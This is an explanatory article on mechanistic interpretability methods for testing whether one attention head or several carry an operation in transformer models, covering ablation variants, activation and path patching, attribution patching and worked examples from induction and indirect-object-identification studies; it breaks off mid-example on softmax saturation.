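# Does one attention head carry an operation, or do several share it? What ablation and patching studies show

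## What an attention head does, and what it means for one to suffice

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which run side by side and move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many studies in this field, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

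Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a network's computation into steps that people can follow. They often assign a step to a particular head, such as copying a name or attending to the previous token. One head may perform the step alone, or several may perform it together. Inspecting a single head does not show which, so researchers intervene on the network's components. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or another uninformative value, to see what the model loses. Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another, to see what changes.

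### The residual stream and the two circuits of a head

Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token), and every head and MLP adds its output to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a head often works with 64 or 128, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact.

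An attention head has two parts. Its QK circuit (the query and key weights) compares the current position with the positions before it to compute attention weights that sum to one. Its OV circuit (the value and output weights) determines what the head writes by applying a fixed linear map to the vector at each attended position and adding the results, weighted by attention, to the current position. A head that copies names, for example, needs a QK circuit that finds the right name and an OV circuit that raises the logit of whatever name the head attends to.

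Leaving aside layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors, the whole attention layer comes to

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big( \sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij}\, W^{h}_{OV}\, x_j \Big)$$

where $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ before the layer and $x_i'$ the stream after it, $H$ is the number of heads, $A^{h}_{ij}$ is the weight with which head $h$ attends from position $i$ to position $j$, and $W^{h}_{OV}$ is that head's OV matrix. The usual description of attention hides this sum. It stacks the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies that vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut the matrix into one block per head, and the product turns into a sum with one term per head. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, still write the layer this way.

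Heads in the same layer all read the same stream, so none of them receives what the others write. Later layers receive only the total, which is the same whether one head supplies a given push towards the name "Mary" or five heads supply a fifth each. Elhage and colleagues point out that the weights can mislead in a related way: a head may have a weight of zero for some token only because another head already attends to that token and produces the needed output. Although the heads' outputs add up in the stream, later heads, MLPs and the final normalisation respond to the total nonlinearly, so the effects of removing two heads need not add up.

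### Two tasks: induction and indirect object identification

In the induction task, a text contains some token A followed by B, and later A again, and the model must predict B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the next word should be "sat". Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the correct output at each position as the token that follows the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank symbol if the current token has not occurred before. Because the rule holds for any A and B, researchers can test it on repeated sequences of random tokens, where no memorised phrase can help. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two behaviours on such sequences. It attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence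 of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises that token's logit (copying).

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attribute the last step to "name mover" heads, which attend from the end of the sentence to the remaining name and copy it.

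### Heads in sequence and heads in parallel

A claim that "several heads" carry a behaviour can mean that they do different steps in sequence or the same step in parallel.

Induction uses two heads in sequence, each performing a different step. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so if B follows A, B's position also carries the information that A came before it. When A appears again, an induction head in a later layer forms a query for A, which matches the key at B's position because of that copied information. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the earlier head's output alters the later head's keys.

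Adding heads to a single layer is a poor substitute for this sequence. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but none in one-layer models. Consistent with this, Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of precision grows at least in proportion to the input length. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed dimension are enough, with precision that grows only as the logarithm of the length, and an existing construction uses one head in each layer. Induction therefore requires two heads in succession, but the task does not require more than one in either layer.

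The name movers are an example of the parallel kind. Wang and colleagues identified three main ones in GPT-2 small, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10, and all three attend to the right name and copy it. They count as parallel because they perform the same operation, even though the head in layer 10 can receive what layer 9 wrote.

Whether one head carries an operation or several share it is mainly a question about heads that work in parallel, and the answer depends on how narrowly one defines the operation. Induction takes at least two heads simply because it has two steps. If the operation is only the second step, attending to the token after the earlier occurrence and copying it, then a count of two would mean that parallel heads share a single step.

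### Necessary, sufficient, and sufficient in principle

The statement that a head "does" something can mean any of three things. The head is necessary if the behaviour fails when researchers remove it alone. It is sufficient within the trained model if the behaviour survives when they keep it and remove the other heads at the same stage. It is sufficient in principle if a model with only one head at that stage could learn the task.

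A toy case shows the difference between being necessary, sufficing in the trained model, and sufficing in principle. Suppose a model outputs the right name whenever its copying heads together add at least 2 points to that name's logit. If heads A and B each add 2 points, either one suffices, so neither is necessary. If each adds only 1 point, both are necessary and neither suffices alone. One head would still be enough in principle, because doubling its output weights would add the missing point. Of the inferences between these properties, the one from sufficing in the trained model to sufficing in principle comes closest to holding, because a head that works without the others shows that suitable weights for a single head exist. But training with a single head might not have found those weights, since this head was trained while the others were active.

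Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found an attention head that was nearly sufficient for a task but hardly necessary for it. They trained a small two-layer, attention-only transformer, with eight heads in its second layer, on an artificial task. Each input showed two images of handwritten characters with randomly assigned labels, then another character from one of the two classes, and the model had to give its label. The intact network reached 99.99% accuracy. Removing its strongest induction head, Head 3, lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other second-layer head had almost no effect. With Head 3 as the only active head in that layer, accuracy was 98%. Singh and colleagues then trained the network from scratch eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only active one. Every run, including the one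 that used the position of the original network's weakest induction head, reached near-perfect performance on the training data, only somewhat later than the full network. They warn that removing heads one by one can lead researchers to dismiss heads that do perform the function.

One head may also suffice in some layers of a model but not in others. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed all but the best head from one layer at a time in trained models. For most layers, one head was enough at test time. But in the last layer of a translation model's attention between source and target sentences, this lowered BLEU, the standard score for translation quality, by at least 13.5 points.

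In patching studies, "sufficient" has another meaning. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish activations that are necessary to maintain a behaviour from those that are sufficient to restore it, and they stress that neither property implies the other. They imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the model is run on random words with the neuron's value from "Nobel Peace" inserted, it outputs "Prize" again. Yet the neuron could not have produced that value without the head, so the inserted value already includes the head's contribution. Saying that a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour is therefore a weaker claim than saying that the behaviour survives when the component's peers are removed.

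### Five ways in which heads can divide a step

Where more than one head might be involved in a step, five arrangements are possible.

- One head performs the step alone. Removing it abolishes the step, and removing any other head leaves the step intact.
- Several heads each supply part of the signal. Each removal weakens the behaviour a little further. This is additive sharing.
- Several heads are active at once and each supplies enough. Nothing much happens until the last of them goes. This is live redundancy.
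- One head performs the step while another contributes little, and the second takes over, at least in part, when the first is gone. This is dormant backup.
- Each head supplies something without which the others' contribution is useless, so that removing any one of them is as bad as removing all. This is joint need.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes similar relations as logic gates: an ADDER gate, where the inputs' contributions add up; an OR gate, where any one input is enough; and an AND gate, where all inputs are required. The OR gate causes the most trouble in practice. A circuit (the subset of components that supposedly carries a behaviour) can reproduce the behaviour with only one input to each OR gate, so a search that favours small circuits discards the other inputs and returns an incomplete circuit.

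An OR gate covers both live redundancy and dormant backup. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) distinguishes the two, calling live redundancy overdetermination and dormant backup preemption, following the philosophy of causation. Researchers can find a dormant backup by ablating a head they already know and looking for components that then start to affect the output. Live redundancy offers no such starting point, so finding it may require a search over sets of heads.

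If a task requires both of two heads, that is weak evidence that they share a step, because they may perform consecutive steps. In the circuits that Chen and colleagues examined, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connected paths for different functions that the task requires. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise give a later head that depends on an earlier one as an example of an AND structure.

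Whether heads look additive or redundant also depends on the metric. Singh and colleagues call their induction heads additive, although removing one barely changed accuracy. When accuracy is near 100%, it doesn't reflect how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the others, so heads whose contributions to the logits add up can look redundant.

### What a wrong count costs

Someone who is wrong about how many heads carry an operation will wrongly predict what happens when one is missing. If the name movers were the only heads in GPT-2 small that could copy the answer in IOI, removing all of them would ruin the model's performance on the task. When Wang and colleagues removed them, the gap between the two names' logits shrank by only 5% because other heads took over the copying, so removing the name movers is not enough to disable the behaviour.

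Removing heads one at a time can also make a group of heads look unimportant. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a transformer with 16 heads in its first layer and an accuracy of 0.843 on a probe task. Removing one of four candidate heads left accuracy between 0.596 and 0.831, depending on the head. Removing all four together reduced it to 0.151, close to the 0.129 measured with every first-layer head removed. Judged by single removals alone, one of the four would have seemed important and another, whose removal lowered accuracy by 0.012, irrelevant. Mueller expects such errors to be common because redundancy is frequent in neural networks, and thinks methods that rely on ablation probably miss more components than researchers assume, though there is no good estimate of how many.

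A large drop in accuracy can also mislead, because removing heads may damage a model in ways unrelated to the step under study. In the same experiment, removing four other heads from the first layer left accuracy at 0.847, so general damage is unlikely to explain the collapse. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) treats such controls as essential, and adds that an ablation at the wrong point in the computation can change the wrong quantity.

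## Choosing the comparison, the replacement value and the score

Before testing a head, researchers have to choose what will replace its output, where in its computation to intervene, and how to score the result. If they patch, they also need a second input for comparison. These choices affect how many heads they find. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, searched GPT-2 small for the heads behind IOI. They missed most of the three name movers when they altered one word of the sentence, but almost every method found all three when they altered two other words.

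### What replaces the head's output

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output on an input $x$ into two parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a reference set of inputs, and $\delta(x)$ is the output's deviation from that average on input $x$. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with $\mu$, so it removes only $\delta(x)$.

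The difference matters because, as Wang and colleagues point out, zero is an arbitrary value for a head's output, and later components may use the head's average output as a fixed offset. They suggest this as a reason why zero ablation gave them noisy results. A head that always writes the same large vector, and has no part in choosing the name, could look necessary for IOI simply because the later layers were trained with that vector present.

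Mean ablation avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the reference set. In every IOI sentence one name occurs twice. If a head signals that a name is repeated, its average output over IOI sentences still contains that signal, so replacing its output with this average doesn't remove the signal. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Robert gave a drink to". These have the same grammar as IOI sentences but no repeated name and no single plausible answer. To keep the grammatical information, Wang and colleagues also averaged separately for each sentence template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

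Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input, drawn at random, so the replacement is a value the head produces, unlike an average. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that zeros and means both take a model too far from activations that can occur. When researchers choose the other input to match the first, for example the same sentence with different names, they often call the procedure counterfactual ablation, though some papers also call this "resample ablation".

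Replacing a head's output with a real value from another input has two effects. If the head's output on a sentence about Anna replaces its output on a sentence about Mary, the model loses the information about Mary and receives false information about Anna. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Only deletion measures what the head contributed. Spoofing can also leave the model with contradictory information of a kind absent from its training.

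Their remedy, optimal ablation, is to replace the output with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{h \leftarrow a}(x),\, \mathcal{M}(x)\big)$$

$\mathcal{M}(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $\mathcal{M}_{h \leftarrow a}(x)$ is the prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of task inputs, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. The optimal constant is the value of $a$ that gives the lowest average loss over $\mathcal{D}$. No other replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average, because a randomly drawn replacement causes the average of the losses that the individual constants would cause, and an average is never lower than the lowest value in it. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond this minimum comes from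 spoofing.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component (attention heads and MLPs together) produced 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resample ablation and 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation. The methods also ranked components differently. Li and Janson considered counterfactual ablation the best of the older measures where a good matched sentence exists. Its rank correlation was 0.907 with optimal ablation, about 0.83 with mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 with zero ablation.

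Optimal ablation also has drawbacks. Researchers have to find the constant by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's mean and trains for up to 1,000 steps per component. The best constant for one head also depends on which other components are missing, so constants fitted one at a time may not be the best ones when several heads are ablated together. And because the training inputs all come from the task, the constant can carry information common to all of them. In IOI, that could include the fact that a name is repeated, which Wang and colleagues took care to remove.

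The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes matters little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the performance of Llama-3.1-8B by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. The difference was within the variation between runs. But in the pilot experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. The study therefore used zero ablation, and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads' complete output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation as a check. This takes little compute and guards against the worst case, in which a head matters only for its constant offset.

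### Where to intervene

Studies usually target the head's whole output, but it is easy to zero the wrong values. To remove one head, a programmer has to zero its slice of the concatenated results before the layer multiplies them by the output matrix. After that multiplication, the same slice holds contributions from every head in the layer.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes this mistake in an existing piece of code and measures its effect. The test used GPT-2 small to complete a repeated sequence of four words. Across all 144 heads, the effects from the faulty and the correct procedure had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001.

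Researchers can also replace only a head's attention pattern, the weights it gives to each position. For example, they might force the head to attend to the previous token while leaving its OV circuit unchanged. This separates where the head attends from what it writes when it attends there. Replacing patterns can show that two heads copy equally well but only one attends to the right name.

Removing a head's whole output changes the residual stream that later heads read, so they may attend elsewhere. If researchers remove a previous-token head, for instance, the induction head that depends on it no longer attends to the right token. The behaviour then fails, even though the previous-token head may not have contributed directly to the answer. Pattern-preserving ablation, which Olsson and colleagues introduced, avoids this by running the model twice. The first run records the attention patterns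 of the intact model. In the second, researchers set the chosen head's output to zero and force the later heads to use the recorded patterns.

Singh and colleagues used a stricter version on their two-layer network. They held the second layer's patterns and value vectors at their intact values and removed the output of every first-layer head. Accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%, so the first-layer heads worked almost entirely through the second layer. Earlier in training, the same intervention did more harm, because the first-layer heads were still contributing to the answer directly.

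Freezing the attention patterns also prevents later heads from compensating by attending differently. This gives a cleaner measure of what a head writes, but a poorer prediction of how the model behaves without that head.

### Heads that share keys and values

In GPT-2, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Gemma 2-2B has 8 query heads and 4 sets of keys and values in each layer. Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B each have 32 query heads and 8 sets per layer.

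Four query heads share each value vector in Llama 3.1-8B, so replacing one vector alters all four heads and cannot show whether one of them carried the step or all of them did. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, avoids this by patching each query head's own vector after attention has combined the values and before the output matrix mixes the heads.

TransformerLens, the software Wessel used, also gives each query head its own copy of the shared key and value weights. This keeps head numbering uniform across models and lets researchers change the keys of one head alone. But such a change puts the model in a state that never arises naturally, because heads that normally share keys then use different ones.

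### The score

GPT-2 small nearly always ranks the right name above the wrong one on IOI, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, because it also gave some probability to other words. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right one.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for locating components. Suppose a head raises the logits of all names equally. This makes the model more likely to produce a name, but doesn't favor Mary over John. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels the head's effect, but the effect still changes each name's probability.

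Scoring by probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues had found two, which they called negative name movers. Zhang and Nanda looked for them by running the model on an altered sentence and inserting each head's output from the original. In the altered run, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Their threshold for detecting a head was an effect of −0.027, and they missed one of the two negative heads because its effect was only −0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detectable. Both were detectable with the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

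Accuracy can miss a head's contribution when the model scores near 0% or 100%. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on simple additions, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, close enough to the ceiling that heads whose contributions add up could look redundant, as they did in the network of Singh and colleagues.

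In an invented example of this, three heads each add 2 points to the logit difference. The rest of the model subtracts 1 point on 90 of 100 test sentences and 3 points on the other 10. For simplicity, only the two names compete, so the model is right whenever the total is above zero.

| Heads removed | Logit difference (one of the 90) | Probability of right name (same sentence) | Loss (same sentence) | Accuracy (all 100) |
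|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 100% |
| One | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Two | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 90% |
| Three | −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0% |

The three heads are additive by construction, so the logit difference falls by 2 points for each one removed. Accuracy makes them look redundant because it doesn't change when any one head is removed, but is lost entirely when all three are.

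Loss, the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, is often suggested as an alternative to accuracy because it changes whenever that probability changes. Every removal in the table raises the loss, but the first adds 0.04 and the third adds 1.00, so additive heads still look partly redundant. The logit difference is the safer choice for testing whether heads' effects add up, although the model's final normalisation can distort that scale too.

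The logit difference covers only the two answers that the researcher picked, so a third word could become more likely than both without changing it. Li and Janson use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which would detect that change because it compares the model's entire output distribution before and after the intervention. But KL divergence cannot distinguish improvement from damage. Removing a head that suppresses the right answer counts as damage because it moves the prediction away from the intact model's.

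### Which words to change

A patching experiment compares a clean input, on which the model shows the behaviour, with a corrupted one, and can only reveal components that respond to the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions of an IOI sentence and what each one traces. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is Mary, the first name mentioned. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the answer John, the second name mentioned, so a head could respond to either the new name or its new position. If the first two names are also swapped, the answer is still John but his name now comes first, so only heads that respond to the name itself should show an effect.

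In their main IOI experiments, Zhang and Nanda altered the second mention of the subject and missed most of the three name movers. When they instead altered the indirect object and the first mention of the subject, keeping the positions the same, nearly all their techniques detected all three. A researcher who had run only the main experiments could have concluded that one head did the copying.

Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of corrupting a word: adding random noise to its embedding, and replacing it with a similar word. On clean sentences, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a word replacement they worked as usual, but with the roles of the two names swapped. After noise they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This brought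 the logit difference to 1.04 after a word replacement and 0.49 after noise, where 1 is full recovery. By some measures, noise even made a head that helps with the task look harmful. They took this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the model's normal working, and recommended replacing words wherever a suitable substitute exists.

Later work has largely followed that advice, and by 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that few recent studies used noise. Li and Janson have since proposed replacing the word's embedding with a trained constant when no natural substitute is available. They tested this on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers five at a time at the last word. Peak recovery was 42.6% with the constant and 20.2% with noise, while average recovery from layers that seemed unimportant fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. The constant thus concentrated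 the measured effect in fewer places, which matters when counting components.

### Restoring a corrupted run or breaking a clean one

Researchers can patch clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour, or corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks it. Zhang and Nanda tested only the first direction and left the comparison to others. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why the two directions can give different results.

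If two heads form an OR gate, corrupting one of them in a clean run changes nothing, because the other still works. In a corrupted run, restoring either head brings the answer back, so restoring the heads one at a time finds both. If they form an AND gate, corrupting either head in a clean run breaks the answer, but restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't bring it back, because the other is still corrupted.

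Restoration is the better way to find redundancy among parallel heads, and a study that only breaks clean runs will tend to count too few heads. Neither test is likely to detect a backup head that is dormant in the clean run when researchers patch one head at a time, because there is little in its clean activation to remove or restore.

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation and a restoration test on TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts a missing value in a table from the other rows. The regression version has 18 layers, each with three heads for attention between columns. In the simpler of two artificial tasks, the model had to predict $y = a \cdot b + c$.

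The choice of test could change whether one head or three appear to carry the computation. With ablation, Head 2's effect peaked at 0.076 standard deviations in layer 0, about five times the peak of any other head. With restoration, all three heads had similar peaks: 0.228 standard deviations for Head 0 in layer 13, 0.196 for Head 1 in layer 12, and 0.228 for Head 2 in layer 6.

Gupta and colleagues describe Head 2 as most necessary in one layer and most restorable in another. But in a standard transformer, heads with the same number in different layers have separate weights, so the two results are about different components. The restoration result, unlike the ablation result, also depends on how the input was corrupted.

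The second task shows how much that dependence can matter. The model had to predict the square of the sum of 50 numbers, and Gupta and colleagues scored each patch by the share of the gap that it closed:

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{\hat{y}_{\text{patched}} - \hat{y}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\hat{y}_{\text{clean}} - \hat{y}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Replacing 25 of the numbers with random values gave an average gap of only about −0.05, because the errors mostly cancelled. Dividing by such a small gap produced large recoveries that changed from one random seed to the next. Shifting ten of the numbers by 3 gave a usable gap of −1.81. Even then, two of the three heads had their largest effects in the wrong direction, at −25.5% and −18.5%. Inserting their clean outputs into a run that had already diverged moved the prediction further from the clean one.

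### Controls

A patch can restore a behaviour for reasons unrelated to the step under study. It may copy the answer itself from one run to the other, or any intervention of the same size might have a similar effect. Wessel's study has a control for each possibility.

The models had to complete three-word patterns of the form ABA or ABB after seeing examples. They often failed with one example but almost always succeeded with ten. Wessel took the outputs of selected heads from a run with ten examples (the donor) and inserted them into a run with one example. In the first control, the donor followed the same rule but had entirely different words, so any remaining effect could not come from the words. In the second, Wessel patched the same number of heads, chosen at random from outside the proposed circuit. The table gives accuracy on the ABA rule in per cent. "Rule heads" are the heads Wessel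 assigns to the circuit's middle stage, which applies the abstract pattern.

| Model | No patch | Rule heads, matching words | Rule heads, different words | All circuit heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 94.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 95.5 | 30.0 |

In Llama, changing the words made no difference, which suggests that these heads carry the rule itself. In Gemma, about two thirds of the gain remained after the words were changed, so part of what the heads pass on is specific to the words. The random heads helped little in any model, and in Gemma they made performance worse.

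Random heads are a weak control if the candidates all come from a few influential layers, because heads in those layers may matter more for every task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* therefore adds a second comparison group to its copying experiment, made up of heads from the same layers as the candidates. The five top heads were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other. Removing a single one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers.

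That clear effect doesn't show that the five heads perform induction. Removing them also hurt the model on additions. The extra damage on the copying task was not reliably greater than for random heads ($p = 0.078$), and it shrank in a larger run ($p = 0.274$). Three of the five are in the first layer, where no earlier head can supply the information about previous tokens that an induction head needs.

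## Finding the candidate heads with path patching and attribution

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and far more groups of three or four, so researchers cannot test every combination. They first make a short list of heads that seem to matter, then examine those closely. The methods for making this list take anywhere from one run of the model to tens of thousands. Some measure only a head's direct effect on the answer, and others also include its effect through later heads.

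### Projecting a head's output onto the answer

The cheapest method is direct logit attribution. A model computes a token's logit by normalising the final residual stream and taking its dot product with a vector that belongs to that token. The stream is a sum of outputs, so if one holds the normalisation fixed, the logit is a sum too, with one term per head. For IOI, head $h$ contributes this much to the logit difference:

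$$\text{DLA}(h) = \frac{h(x)\cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})}{\sigma(x)}$$

Here $h(x)$ is what the head writes at the last position, $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the two names' vectors, and $\sigma(x)$ is the number by which the final layer norm divides the stream. (The layer norm's other operations are linear, and one can fold them into the names' vectors.)

Removing a head can change the logit difference by an amount different from the head's score, because $\sigma(x)$ depends on the whole stream, including that head's output. If removing the head lowers $\sigma$ by 10%, every other contribution grows by 11%. Wang and colleagues left out the division by $\sigma(x)$ when they compared the name movers' outputs with the names' vectors, and acknowledged that this puts the scores on the wrong scale. They had tried to approximate the layer norm's effect, but found that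 this was complicated and gave similar results.

Direct logit attribution finds only heads that write towards the answer at the last position. The previous-token head in an induction circuit writes at an earlier position, so its score is zero even if the model's answer depends on it. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that, in general, direct effects are easy to compute for every component but miss any component that contributes only through others.

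### Path patching, step by step

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find those other heads. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output and lets the change spread through the rest of the model, so it mixes all the head's effects. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen destination.

Path patching needs an original sentence, a second sentence, a sender and one or more receivers. In the IOI study, the second sentence was the original with its names replaced by three unrelated random names. The sender is a head, and each receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final residual stream.

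1. Run the model on both sentences and store the activations.
2. Begin a new run on the original sentence. Give the sender its stored output from the second sentence, and freeze every other head at its stored output from the original.
3. Recompute the MLPs and layer norms between the sender and the receiver.
4. Save the value that the receiver would take in this run.
5. Run the original sentence again with nothing frozen, but replace the receiver's value with the saved one. Everything after the receiver now responds as it normally would.

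The sender's score is the resulting change in the logit difference. Wang and colleagues averaged this change over more than 200 sentence pairs. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the last step only converts the saved stream into logits.

Step 2 determines what counts as a direct effect by freezing the other heads' outputs. The sender's change can then travel only along the residual stream and through the MLPs, which step 3 recomputes. If an MLP turns a head's output into a push towards "Mary", path patching counts that push as part of the head's direct effect, but direct logit attribution does not.

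Frozen heads also cannot respond to changes in one another. Wang and colleagues note that later name movers and backup name movers depend on earlier ones, and that path patching ignores this. A path patching score therefore measures a head's effect along one route, not how much worse the model would perform without that head.

### Working back from the output

Wang and colleagues first tested every head as sender, with the final residual stream as receiver. They found only a few heads in the last layers with a large effect, including the three name movers. They then looked for the earlier heads that influence these.

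An earlier head can influence a later one by changing its query, keys or values. The query specifies what to match, the keys determine which positions match it, and the values determine what information the later head takes from the positions it attends to. Each of the three can serve as the receiver in a new round of path patching.

Wang and colleagues patched only the paths into the name movers' queries, not those into their keys or values. The name movers' OV circuits seemed simply to copy names, so the values needed no further explanation. The keys at the remaining name's position probably held little information about the task, because that name comes early in the sentence. Patching the paths into the queries identified four more heads. As a check, they patched all four at once, and the name movers' attention moved towards the repeated name. They then traced what these four heads depend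 on, mostly through their values, and continued in this way back to the early layers.

In each round, researchers judge which inputs to follow and how large an effect must be to count. The threshold for effect size directly affects how many heads they find. If twenty heads each supply a twentieth of a signal, none may stand out, and the search could stop there or pick up only the few with the largest effects.

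Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised path patching to any number of paths, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field. The method still takes a lot of computation. Testing 144 senders on 200 sentence pairs takes 28,800 patched runs for one set of receivers, and larger models have many more components. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model from DeepMind, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a text of 1,024 tokens, each of which would need its own run to patch exactly.

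### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces those runs with an estimate. Let $x$ be the clean input, $x'$ the corrupted one and $L$ the score, for instance the logit difference. The estimated effect of patching head $h$ is

$$\hat{I}(h) = \big(h(x') - h(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\bigg|_{x}$$

The first factor is the change that the patch would make to the head's output. The second is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each number in that output changes. Computing the first factor for all heads takes two forward passes, and computing the second takes one backward pass, so the number of passes per sentence pair does not grow with the number of heads.

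Unlike direct logit attribution, attribution patching estimates a head's total effect, including its effect through later heads. But it assumes that the score changes at a constant rate as the head's output goes from its clean value to its corrupted one.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching estimates with the results of exact patching. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. The error was 18% for IOI in GPT-2, 20% for IOI in Llama 3.1-8B, and 53% for factual recall in Llama. It came mainly from the nonlinear response of the rest of the network to the patch, a response that local properties of the patched component barely predicted.

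Errors of this size can keep a head off the list of candidates. On IOI, exact patching ranked head 4.11 in GPT-2 small (layer 4, head 11) seventh of the 144 heads, with an effect of 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who kept only the top twenty heads by attribution would have missed it, even though it belongs to the known circuit. Wang and colleagues had identified it as a previous-token head, while Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head.

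### How a saturated softmax hides a head

A softmax turns match scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. When one position's score is far above the rest, its weight is close to 1 and small changes in the scores hardly move it, so the gradient is almost zero even if a large change would redirect the attention completely.

Suppose a copying head attends only to "Mary" and "John", and let $s$ be Mary's match score minus John's. The weight on "Mary" is then $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The head adds $5(2p-1)$ to the logit difference, so it adds 5 when it attends fully to "Mary" and subtracts 5 when it attends fully to "John". An earlier steering head supplies all of $s$ through the copying head's query. The value of $s$ is 6 on the clean sentence and 0 on the corrupted one.

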